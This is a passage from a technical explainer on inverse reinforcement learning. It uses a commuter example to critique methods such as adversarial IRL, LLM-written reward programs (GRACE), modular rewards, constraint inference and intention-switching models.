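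The form of the reward limits what a reader can conclude about particular pairs. The model has 15 numbers, so it cannot set 78 interactions independently, and an exhibit with a large value in θ will tend to interact with many others. All eight strongest pairs included exhibit 3 or exhibit 12, which may come from the gallery or from the formula. A weighted sum with a few added products would be a useful comparison, since each product could be zero.

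Distances raise a further problem because a visitor's position determines all 13 of them. Nobody can walk towards exhibit 12 while keeping the other distances at their medians, and many of the combinations in the interaction test correspond to no place in the room. This makes "the effect of exhibit 12, other things equal" hard to interpret, even in an additive model. A map of the total reward across the floor would avoid this problem, and a curator could read it quickly. It would show where people like to stand, but without separate components it could not predict how that would change if the curator moved an exhibit.

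## Rewards learned as neural networks or written as programs

A weighted sum cannot represent an exception, such as the commuter's dislike of the park after dark, unless the analyst anticipates it and adds a feature for it. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that choosing features by hand takes labour and knowledge of the task, and that if an essential feature is left out, learning from demonstrations cannot make up for it.

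Many researchers therefore use a *neural network* to compute the reward. The network takes a list of numbers describing the situation, forms many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and combines the results, often in several layers. The nonlinear functions let the effect of one input depend on another. For example, a network could learn from the commuter's walks that greenery affects the reward differently after dark, if its inputs include the time of day.

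Maximum-entropy estimation works for networks with little change. The analyst compares how often the person visits each state with how often the model predicts she will, then adjusts the network to raise the reward of states whose visits the model underpredicts. This changes thousands or millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own, whereas fitting a weighted sum changes one weight per named feature.

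Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of IRL, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to read through. Route quality improved by 16–24%, which is good evidence that the reward is useful for recommending routes, but the improvement doesn't show how much extra travel time people would accept to avoid a hill.

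### Learning a reward with a classifier

The methods described so far solve the planning problem again each time the reward changes, which is slow in a large world and usually requires a transition model. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both requirements by training two models against each other. One is a policy that generates behaviour. The other is a classifier, which looks at a single step and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. Training repeats four steps:

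1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell these steps from the demonstrator's.
3. Convert the classifier's output into a reward for each step.
4. Improve the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

The classifier has a particular form:

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s))

where f is a score that the classifier learns and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. The policy's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

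Suppose the policy currently goes through the park half the time when it reaches the park gate, B, while the commuter goes through 88.1% of the time. If the classifier sees equally many steps at B from each, the best classifier gives a "through" step a 63.8% chance of being hers, since 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.5) = 0.638, and an "around" step a 19.3% chance. The policy then earns +0.57 for going through and −1.43 for going around, so it learns to go through more often. Once it behaves exactly as she does, the classifier cannot tell their steps apart, and D is one half for every step.

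At that point exp f must equal π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of her own choice probabilities. This is the log-policy reward again, which fits any behaviour perfectly and explains none of it. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. The two terms that contain h have the form of potential shaping, so they can capture anything that only moves value between steps, and g can represent the reward itself.

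### When the reward term is the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions. Each action must have a certain outcome. The true reward must depend only on the state. All states must be linked through choices, a condition that Cao and colleagues also place on state-only rewards. Finally, training must have found the best possible classifier. The score then equals the action value minus the soft value, or

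f = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as the split score. Linking ensures there is essentially one way to divide it, so g matches r and h matches V.

The outcomes of the commuter's walk are certain, but the walk fails the second condition because no state-only reward can explain why she prefers the park at B. If the analyst lets g depend on the action as well, the classifier can learn this preference, but g is no longer unique because the classifier performs equally well with different pairs of g and h. For heading towards the park, g is −0.28 if h is zero everywhere, and −2, the original reward, if h equals the soft value.

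A state-only reward could fit if the park and the path around it were separate states, but then the linking condition would fail. Everyone who reaches either path has passed the gate, so subtracting 3 from the reward at the gate and adding 3 to the reward on both paths would not change the commuter's choices. Fu and colleagues note that linking holds if, for example, a person can get from any state to any other and can also stay in each. If the commuter could stay in each state, the record of her walks would have to show how often she did.

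Other human tasks break the conditions in other ways:

- Chance affects most outcomes, because buses run late and other drivers react. The score is then only a noisy estimate of the quantity in the proof.
- People often care about the action itself. A driver may dislike braking hard even when it brings the car to the same place at the same speed.
- Many models include a clock in the state. Every choice at 8:00 leads to some state at 8:15, so nobody ever chooses between a state at 8:15 and one at 9:00, and the two are never linked. An analyst could add any amount to all the rewards at 9:00 without changing the predicted behaviour.

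Fu and colleagues tested their method on demonstrations from trained policies, not people. In a world of 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version that also used actions recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it in a world with new transition probabilities did only slightly better than chance. In a maze, the researchers learned the reward and then moved the opening in a wall to the other side. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently, because the other rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

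A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learnt to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The reward partly transferred to the changed body: the new policy scored 130.3, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that copies behaviour without recovering a reward, scored −58.8 because the gait it had learnt no longer worked.

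Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the version with actions scored 1,839.8. An analyst may therefore have to choose between a reward that fits well and one that is more plausibly the true reward.

In the robot tasks, Fu and colleagues used a neural network only for the shaping term and made the reward term a weighted sum. An analyst of human behaviour who wants a readable reward could do the same, with named features in the weighted sum and a network for the shaping term, which nobody needs to read.

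### Daily activities in Singapore

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, used networks for both terms and tried to explain them afterwards, which is called *post-hoc explanation*. The data came from a household travel survey in Singapore, in which each person reported one day's trips between June 2012 and May 2013. Removing incomplete records left 21,936 people and 50,807 trips.

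The model divides each day into 96 intervals of 15 minutes. In each interval, a person is at home, at work, at school, travelling or doing something else, and chooses what to do next. People must travel before changing activity. The state consists of the time, the current activity, how long it has lasted, how many activities the person has done that day and how long they have been away from home. The networks also receive personal details such as age, income, gender, car ownership and type of employment.

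The policy, reward and shaping networks each have three layers. The recovery proof does not apply, because the reward term takes the action as an input and the state includes a clock, either of which is enough to invalidate the proof here.

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. For each test person, the model had to generate a whole day from the personal details alone.

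| Model | Intervals predicted correctly | Edits needed, as a share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain (time and current activity only) | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Logit model | 74.9% | 24.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 77.3% | 21.7% |
| Adversarial IRL | 80.4% | 18.9% |

Behaviour cloning used the same policy network, so the improvement of about three percentage points comes from how the adversarial method trains it. The people in the test set lived in the same city in the same year as those in the training set. The study did not test whether the reward predicts behaviour after a change, such as a new railway line or different school hours.

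To make the policy readable, Liang and colleagues trained a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates a complex one. Their surrogate was a logit model, with one coefficient for each combination of input and activity, fitted to the policy network's output probabilities. They repeated the fit on 100 random samples of the data to see which coefficients kept the same sign.

The coefficients match familiar routines. Travel is most common from 6 to 8 a.m. and from 4 to 8 p.m. The longer someone has been out, the more likely they are to travel or go home. Women are more likely than men to be at home or doing "other" activities, and full-time employees are more likely to travel than part-time or self-employed workers.

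The surrogate predicted 77.5% of intervals correctly, better than the 75.0% of a logit model fitted to the real days but worse than the network's 80.4%. As an explanation, the surrogate leaves out whatever makes the network more accurate. How often the two agree would be a more direct measure of how well the surrogate explains the network, because two models can have similar accuracy and make different mistakes.

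To explain the reward, the researchers computed it at each of the 96 steps of a person's day. They grouped people with similar sequences of rewards, and added up each sequence to get the day's total. One group was mostly students, one was mostly full-time workers, one was a mixture of the two, and one was mostly homemakers and retired people. Rewards were lowest when someone stopped an activity and began to travel. The reward for an activity rose at first and fell once the activity had lasted long enough. Regular school and work days had the highest totals.

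Liang and colleagues interpret these values as preferences. They suggest that most people dislike travelling, that each activity has a preferred length, and that students may get a greater sense of accomplishment from their days than workers do. Women made up about 20% of the group with the highest totals and more than 70% of the group with the lowest. The researchers think this difference may reflect household duties that society undervalues.

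The whole pattern has a simpler explanation. Liang and colleagues define the reward as the classifier's full score, including the shaping term, and a perfectly trained classifier's score is the logarithm of the probability of the person's action. Suppose a worker stays at work for nine hours on average, or 36 intervals, and is equally likely to leave in any of them. The log probability of staying for another interval is −0.03, and that of leaving is −3.58. Leaving would therefore appear very unpleasant even if she loved her journey home, because she does it only once a day. As the usual time for leaving approaches, staying becomes less probable, so its score falls. The scores added over a day measure how predictable the day is, so very predictable days, such as school days, get high totals.

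If the researchers instead plotted the reward term alone, behaviour still does not determine its values, because of the action and the clock. In either case, totals cannot be reliably compared between people. Adding the same amount to every reward a homemaker receives would not change her predicted behaviour, because her day has 96 steps whatever she does. We therefore cannot infer from her choices that her day is worth less to her than a student's day is to the student. Plotting the rewards against the policy network's log probabilities would show how much of the pattern is due to predictability. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that how these values relate to what people feel is largely unexplored.

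### What an explanation of the policy adds

The commuter's reward for setting off towards the park is −2, but she does so on three evenings out of four because of what lies beyond the gate. The −2 alone is therefore not enough to predict this habit. An explanation of her policy would include the habit and the fact that she is less likely to turn that way when the gate is locked, because her policy depends on what she wants, the options she has and what she expects to follow.

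An explanation of the policy shows what people do, when, and in which circumstances. Readers can check it by counting. For example, anyone with the Singapore survey can verify that travel peaks between 6 and 8 in the morning, but they can't verify by counting that leaving work has a low reward.

However, such an explanation, like behaviour cloning, goes out of date when constraints change. If employers moved the start of work from eight to ten, the coefficients for the morning would no longer hold.

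### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) also used an inferred reward to compare groups of people in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player controlled a chef and tried to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. The player's onions were close to the stove, but the chef in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk much further to get onions. A player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for cooking. Players did not know that the other chef was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

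In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001), but it is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlap considerably. By the third round, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Players who had received help in the second round now shared more, and those who had received none shared about as much as before.

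For the reward, the researchers used first-round traces that began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. There were 2,958 traces, and 476 of them ended in sharing. The inputs were nine hand-chosen features, expressed as 18 numbers:

- the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove
- the direction she faced, and where she was on the shortest path to the stove
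- whether she had an onion, whether the other chef had one, and whether there was one on the bridge or in the pot.

A network with one layer of 200 units turned these numbers into a reward. The researchers trained it with the maximum-entropy method, without a classifier. They did not have to specify how the features combine, but they still had to choose the features.

They fitted separate rewards to the Latino players' traces, the White players' traces, the traces that ended in sharing and those that did not. To interpret each reward, they divided its average along a sharing trace by its average along a cooking trace. This ratio was highest for the reward fitted to sharing traces, followed by the Latino, White and non-sharing rewards. They also compared the values of individual features. With the value of onions in a player's own pot set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27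 in the Latino players' reward and 0.08 in the White players'.

These two numbers are far easier to understand than the 200 units they summarize, but they leave out detail. In a nonlinear network, the value of one feature can depend on the others, so a player near the bridge may value the other chef's onion differently from one near the stove. The numbers also need error estimates that account for the 2,958 traces coming from 300 people.

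The difference also may not reflect culture, or even altruism. Women made up 77.9% of the White players and 51.8% of the Latino players, and the researchers mention that gender and political leaning may also influence sharing. They paid players a fixed amount however many soups they delivered, so sharing did not reduce a player's pay. They also did not ask what players believed about the other chef. Someone who thought the game was supposed to be cooperative would have shared onions without caring about the other chef.

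In the first of two transfer tests, the researchers applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts, where sharing took fewer steps than cooking, more steps, or about the same number. The Latino players' reward gave a higher sharing ratio in every layout.

The second test used a different task, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers translated by hand "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource", and added a penalty for running out of money. Agents trained on the Latino players' values gave more often than those trained on the White players' values.

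This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the agents differ only in how much they value the other's having money (0.27 or 0.08). No people played the new layouts or the donation task, so we do not know whether the two groups would differ there in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this with people. A value learned from sharing onions may not apply to money, and they cite a finding that Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local tradition of gifts.

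### Rewards written as programs

A researcher can require the reward to be readable from the start, rather than explaining a network afterwards. *GRACE* ("Generating Rewards As CodE"; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program.

The method starts with traces from an expert and traces from a policy that acts at random. The language model receives some expert traces and writes an initial set of programs that each take a state and return a number. An evolutionary search then improves these programs, scoring each by how well it separates expert states from other states under the classifier formula of Fu and colleagues. In each round, the search picks programs to revise, favouring the better ones, and gives the language model their code along with examples they got wrong. The model writes corrected versions, and the search keeps the best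 programs from the old and new sets. In the main experiments, it kept 20 programs and ran for 100 rounds.

If necessary, the researchers then train an agent on the best program and add its behaviour to the examples the program should score low. This exposes loopholes, because behaviour that earns a high reward without completing the task becomes a new counterexample.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions such as "go to the red ball"; on MuJoCo, which simulates the physics of walking and running robots; and on the Clock app on an Android phone. For BabyAI and MuJoCo, they trained new agents on GRACE's reward programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL. GRACE had eight expert traces per BabyAI task, whereas GAIL had 2,000. In MuJoCo, GAIL had 200 traces.

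| Task | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, one reward for many tasks (success rate) | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| BabyAI, open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| BabyAI, open the door that matches the key | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| BabyAI, move two balls to the correct rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo, one-legged hopper (score) | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,212 |
| MuJoCo, humanoid (score) | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,455 |

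GRACE needs far fewer demonstrations than GAIL to reach good results in BabyAI. In a few BabyAI tasks, agents did better with GRACE's program than with the true reward. For opening a door specified by its location, they succeeded every time with the program and 39% of the time with the true reward. The true reward comes only at the end of a task, while a program can also reward progress towards it. On the humanoid, GAIL did better than GRACE, perhaps because the language model has difficulty with long lists of numbers.

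The only human demonstrations are the 28 Android traces, in which people set a timer, started a stopwatch or paused one. A bot produced the expert traces for BabyAI. GRACE therefore provides evidence that a language model can find a usable program for a well-defined task, but much less evidence about people.

### Whether readable code is the right objective

For the timer task, Sapora and colleagues include the reward program in their paper, and anyone who knows some Python can follow it. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits, and 100 once the digits match the requested time. A reader can see that the program counts the timer as set before anyone has started it, and can ask whether the user wanted that. The program also defaults to one minute if the instruction doesn't specify a time. Finding such assumptions in a neural network would take many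 experiments.

The printed program for the hopper is much shorter but also much less informative. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered state variables, and the justification given in its comments is that certain values are typical of the expert. It does not mention moving forward or staying upright, so a reader who did not know the task could not guess what the robot was supposed to do.

The comments are also misleading. One describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first variable, but in the code a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5, while a value of +1 lowers it by only 2. Running such a program on a few chosen states is safer than relying on the language model's description of it.

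Clear code can still describe the wrong goal. For the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. For the task with two balls, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they ended up. The researchers say that adding a suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone has to know the intended goal to recognise the error, and in a study of people, that goal is what the analyst is trying to find out.

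These mistakes are possible because the search gives a perfect score to any program that ranks every expert state above every non-expert state. In the Android data, the non-expert states came from different apps, such as Calculator and Calendar, so a program could score well by recognising the Clock app. Similarly, if we compared the last step of each of the commuter's walks with random wandering around the town, a program that returned 1 at home and 0 elsewhere would separate them well. That program would be readable and partly true, but it would omit the park.

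Comparing a commuter's route with a random walk reveals where she is going. To estimate how many extra minutes she would accept for a greener route, we have to compare the sensible routes home. GRACE's BabyAI experiments used only the last state of each expert trace as a positive example, which suits tasks with a clear end. The method has not yet been shown to recover such trade-off rates from human behaviour.

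When several programs separate the traces equally well, the choice among them depends on the language model's prior over plausible goals. This prior plays the same role as an analyst's choice of features, which probably explains why eight traces are enough. It also favours familiar goals. If someone walks past a shop every day to see a friend, a language model might write a reward for shopping.

### Tasks with stages

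The order in which an agent opens two doors is difficult to capture because it depends on the past. Once both doors are open, the state may look the same whichever one the agent opened first. Similarly, if the commuter has a letter to post on her way home, arriving with the letter still in her bag is worth less than arriving without it, although she is in the same place.

A *reward automaton* handles such tasks by adding a record of progress to the state. It consists of stages and rules for moving between them. The commuter's automaton would have two stages, "letter not posted" and "letter posted", and passing the letterbox would move her from the first to the second. The reward then depends on both the place and the stage. A reader can understand the stages from a small diagram.

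Memarian and colleagues infer the stages by asking a demonstrator questions. Their method proposes a sequence of subgoals, such as the letterbox followed by home, and the demonstrator tries it and reports whether it completed the task. The method builds an automaton from the answers, then fits a neural-network reward to the successful demonstrations. If a policy trained on that reward fails too often, the method looks for a sequence that the automaton got wrong and asks more questions. In simulated navigation tasks with long sequences and repeated subgoals, the resulting policy was at least nine times as likely to complete the task as the alternatives.

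The automaton makes the order of the subgoals readable, but the reward within each stage is still a network and is hard to explain for the same reasons as before. The method also needs a demonstrator who will try wrong sequences, such as going home before posting the letter, and a record of the commuter's ordinary evenings might not contain any.

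## Separating several objectives in one stretch of behaviour

People often want several things at once. Walkers on rough ground want a route that is both short and flat, and *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reports that they accept a longer path when the direct one has greater changes in height. People also want different things at different moments, even within a single walk. A weighted sum of features adds up all the objectives at every step with the same weights, so it can describe objectives that a person pursues together but not those she pursues in turn.

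Suppose that on Sundays the commuter walks home past a row of small parks. At each park, the path through takes two minutes longer than the path around and has one unit of greenery, and both paths lead to the next park. She sets off in the mood for a stroll, with her usual weights, and goes through 88.1% of the parks. Later she gets hungry. Her weight on each minute is still −0.5, but her weight on greenery is now zero, so she goes through only 26.9% of the parks.

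If she is hungry at half of the parks on average, she walks through 57.5% of them overall. A single reward fitted to her record gives greenery a weight of +1.3, or 2.6 minutes per unit. She never trades at that rate, since she would accept six extra minutes when strolling and none when hungry. The single reward also predicts a 57.5% chance of crossing at every park, whereas on a typical walk she crosses several parks in a row and then avoids several in a row.

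If the analyst had recorded her hunger, multiplying greenery by hunger would solve the problem, as it did with greenery and darkness. Usually nobody has recorded it, so the analyst has to infer from her actions both what she wanted and when she wanted it. An *intention* is one of the reward functions that a person may follow at different moments.

### Adding up the values of separate modules

For objectives that people pursue together, Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, divide a task into *modules*, such as avoiding obstacles and approaching targets. Each module has its own states, transition model and reward, but all of them share the same actions, because the person has only one body. The analyst computes the action values for each module as if it were the whole task, then adds them:

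Q(s, a) = Σ wₙ Qₙ(sₙ, a)

where sₙ is the part of the situation that matters for module n, and wₙ is the module's weight. The person chooses among the totals by the softmax rule. In the earlier models, she made one plan for the sum of her objectives. In this one, she makes a separate plan for each objective and adds up the results.

Splitting the task into modules saves a great deal of computation. Rothkopf and Ballard simulated a walker on a pavement with three modules (targets, obstacles and the path) of 121 states each, or 363 in total. A single model of every combination would need over 1.7 million states. Doubling a module's reward also doubles its action values, so the analyst can solve each module once, for a reward of 1, and then only has to estimate three weights. The weights summed to 1, and in 100 simulated runs for each set of weights, the typical error was below 0.15 for almost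 every set. The estimates became unreliable when the walker passed fewer than about 20 objects.

The published likelihood mistakenly replaces the softmax of the summed values with a product of separate softmaxes, as if each module had chosen the action independently. Suppose one module assigns the first of two actions a value 2 higher than the second, and another module does the reverse. The summed values are equal, so each action should have a probability of 50%, but the product gives each of them 0.881 × 0.119, or 10.5%. The errors in the simulations were still small, and later work on human walkers used the correct formula.

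There is some direct evidence that people value objectives separately. Rothkopf and Ballard cite a 2009 experiment by Gershman and colleagues, in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each. A model that learnt separate values for the two hands described their choices better.

### People walking among targets and obstacles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied the modular approach to 25 people. Each wore a headset that showed a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres, and walked through it along a curved path among 12 targets and 12 obstacles. The researchers told them to walk normally, but to give priority to certain parts of the task:

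- Task 1: follow the path
- Task 2: follow the path and avoid obstacles
- Task 3: follow the path and collect targets
- Task 4: do all three.

There was no payment. A fanfare sounded when someone hit a target that mattered for the task, and a buzzer sounded when they hit an obstacle that mattered. Because of the instructions, the researchers knew the objective independently of the behaviour, which is rare in studies of people. But the instructions didn't specify any numbers, so the researchers can use them to check whether an estimated reward moves in the right direction, but not whether it has the right size.

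Zhang and colleagues gave each module its own discount factor as well as its own reward. An object at distance d contributes

r γᵈ

to the value of a move, where d is the distance that remains after the move. The model adds up the contributions of all the objects. Each person did each task four times, with a new layout every time, and the researchers fitted the model to three of the walks and tested it on the fourth.

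The estimated rewards followed the instructions. Obstacles counted for more when people had to avoid them, and targets counted for more when people had to collect them. Obstacles also had some weight when they were irrelevant, perhaps because people are used to avoiding real ones. In Task 4, with the sizes of the three rewards scaled to sum to 1, the averages were:

| Module | Reward (size) | Discount factor |
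|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.180 | 0.768 |
| Obstacles | 0.422 | 0.679 |
| Path | 0.398 | 0.936 |

The researchers could almost reproduce these values without the data from Task 4. They took the target reward from Task 3, the obstacle reward from Task 2 and the average of the path rewards from both tasks, which gave 0.177, 0.415 and 0.408. This is good evidence that the modules measure something stable, at least on average across people, although the values for irrelevant objects were not stable between tasks.

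At close range, avoiding an obstacle matters more than twice as much as reaching a target, as the table suggests, but the influence of an obstacle fades faster with distance. Beyond about ten units, a target has more effect on the direction of the next step than an obstacle does. The reward and the discount factor therefore have to be interpreted together. They are also hard to estimate separately if most of the objects that affect a person's choices are at similar distances, because a larger reward with steeper discounting would fit about as well.

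Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by putting the model in the same position as the person and comparing the directions the two chose. A random choice would be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

| Average error in degrees | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Rewards fixed by the instructions | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| All discount factors fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
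| Bayesian IRL without modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |

In the second row, the model used a reward of 1 or −1 for every module mentioned in the instructions and 0 for the others, and estimated only the discount factors. It did about as well as the full model in Tasks 1 and 2, and was two or three degrees worse in Tasks 3 and 4. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which objects matter, and estimating the sizes of the rewards adds relatively little.

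### Why the sum of the best plans is not the best plan

Each module's action values are calculated as if the person will go on to do whatever is best for that module, but she can't do this for all of them if they require different actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the error as an inversion of a maximum and a sum. The model adds up the best outcome for each objective instead of finding the best total that a single course of action can achieve, so it overestimates the value of any position from which the objectives require different actions.

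Suppose the commuter is standing between a café and a bookshop, each one step away, and has time for only one of them. Each is worth 1 to her, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Her best plan is to go to either one immediately, for a value of 1. In the modular model, going to the café is worth 1 for the café and 0 for the bookshop. Waiting is worth 0.9 for each place, because she could still go there next. The total for waiting is 1.8, so she waits, and one step later the calculation is the same. If the two places are worth r₁ and r₂, she stays there for ever whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. Under the softmax rule, she would eventually leave by chance.

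*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed how to avoid the problem. If each module learns its values from what the person actually goes on to do, using a method called Sarsa, the summed values lead to the best overall policy. But those values change whenever any weight changes, so an analyst could no longer solve each module once and rescale it. Rothkopf and Ballard cite the result for Sarsa, but their estimates use modules solved in isolation.

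Zhang and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the person heads straight for each object. This is reasonable for a target but odd for an obstacle. Someone planning only to avoid an obstacle could usually step around it without losing any reward, so a distant obstacle would have a value of zero, but their model gives it a negative value. The discount factor for obstacles is therefore better read as a measure of how early people start to swerve than of how patient they are.

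Whether this is a fault depends on how people choose. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could compute a full plan for a cluttered room in real time, and that adding up simple values is more plausible. If they are right, an analyst who assumed perfect joint planning would misinterpret the behaviour. If the commuter hesitated between the café and the bookshop, for example, the analyst would infer that she liked standing there. Their study doesn't establish how people choose, because the model without modules had a fixed discount factor and relied on approximations to handle a very large state space. A fairer comparison would have used a model with the same objects and discount factors but a single plan.

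### Goals and constraints

Some considerations do not seem to trade off against anything. The commuter will walk further for greenery, but she won't climb into a building site however many minutes it would save. A *hard constraint* is a state that the person never enters, whatever the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates constraints that everyone shares from preferences that differ between people. It uses the maximum-entropy model, but gives any route through a forbidden state zero probability.

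Behaviour can reveal a constraint. Suppose a lane from the original park gate, B, leads home in 8 minutes and, like the path around the park, has no greenery. Under the commuter's weights, she should take it on 10.7% of her visits to the gate. If she never takes it, forbidding the lane raises the average log probability of her choices there by 0.11, because the model no longer assigns it any probability. If the lane took 14 minutes, its probability would be only 0.6%, and forbidding it would raise the average by only 0.006. Shah and colleagues add constraints one at a time, always forbidding the unvisited state that gives the largest gain, and stop when the gain per trace falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, used in one of their tests, the 8-minute lane would count as forbidden and the 14-minute lane as merely unattractive.

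The method can't distinguish a prohibition from a strong dislike. If the commuter avoids the short lane because of a dog, she might still use it when she is very late, but the model rules that out. The method can also treat places as forbidden only because they are missing from the data. Shah and colleagues simulated two kinds of walker on a small grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, neither of which could enter water. From a mixture of 20 unlabelled traces, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no walker had happened to visit.

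Over 50 repetitions, about 87% of the squares the method marked were truly forbidden, and it found about 96% of all the forbidden squares. A version that assumed a single kind of walker scored 86% and 94%, and its average log probability per trace was only 0.03 lower. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that finding the constraints required separating the two groups. The method has not yet been tested on human data.

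### Assigning each step to an intention

Shah and colleagues assign each whole trace to one kind of person. For the commuter's Sunday walks, we have to assign each step to an intention without knowing the intentions in advance. We could fit a reward to each part of the walk if we knew when she was hungry, but we need the rewards to work out when she was hungry.

*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) deals with this by alternating between them:

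1. Guess a reward for each intention and a rule for how she switches.
2. For every step, calculate the probability that she was following each intention.
3. Re-estimate each intention's reward from all the steps, counting each step in proportion to its probability under that intention. Update the switching rule in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the current guess gives greenery a weight of +3 when she is strolling and 0 when she is hungry. She is equally likely to start in either state of mind, and has a 10% chance of switching to the other before each new park. One Sunday she goes through three parks and then around the next three.

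| Park | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | through | through | through | around | around | around |
| Probability that she was strolling | 84% | 81% | 66% | 12% | 4% | 4% |

Her objective at the third park is less certain than at the first two because she may already have been hungry by then. To re-estimate the rewards, we add up the probabilities in the table. We attribute about 2.3 of the parks she crossed and 0.2 of those she went around to strolling, which gives greenery a weight of +3.4 in the strolling reward. The corresponding totals for hunger are 0.7 and 2.8, which give greenery a weight of −0.4. Estimates from a single walk put the two rewards too far apart, so in practice we would sum over many walks.

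Only the order of her choices shows that she had two intentions. Without it, a single reward that sends her through 57.5% of the parks would fit equally well. The order also affects how each choice is interpreted. If she crossed two parks, went around the next, then crossed two more, there would be a 75% chance that she was strolling when she went around the third park, despite the unusual choice. Without the order, that chance would be only 14%, and hunger would seem the more likely explanation.

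### When people switch

The answer therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about switching, and four recent methods make different assumptions. Dynamic IRL (Ashwood and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward as a blend of a few maps of desirable places, in proportions that drift smoothly over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) proposed hierarchical inverse Q-learning, in which the person jumps between intentions. The jumps follow a *Markov chain*, so their probability depends only on the present intention. SWIRL (Ke and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability depend on the person's state too, and lets the reward depend on a short stretch of history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduced PRISM, which uses a recurrent neural network, which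 keeps a running summary of everything so far.

| Method | Assumption | What it would mean on the Sunday walk |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Smooth drift | Her interest in greenery fades from park to park |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Markov chain | She has the same chance of getting hungry at every park |
| SWIRL | Present state and short history | She is more likely to get hungry beside a bakery |
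| PRISM | Summary of the whole trace so far | She is more likely to get hungry the further she has walked |

A Markov chain can't represent hunger that builds up, because it has no record of how long someone has been walking. SWIRL can include some history by treating each recent sequence of states as a new state, but in a labyrinth with 127 places, two-step sequences require 16,129 states.

Zhu and colleagues' method predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL did, both in a simulated grid and in recordings of mice, and they conclude from this that intentions change abruptly. The simulation is weak evidence of abrupt change, since they programmed the agent to switch that way. Their method also did better than dynamic IRL in the simulation when limited to one intention, so part of its advantage came from the way it solves for rewards, not from switching.

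### PRISM on a simulated task, mice and robot arms

At each step, PRISM's network reads the state and the action and gives a probability f to every intention. The method then multiplies this by the probability of the observed action under that intention's policy and rescales:

P(intention k at step t) = fₖ πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σ fⱼ πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

These probabilities serve as the weights for re-estimating the rewards and as the targets for training the network. Sheng and colleagues prove that the two updates can be done separately without approximation.

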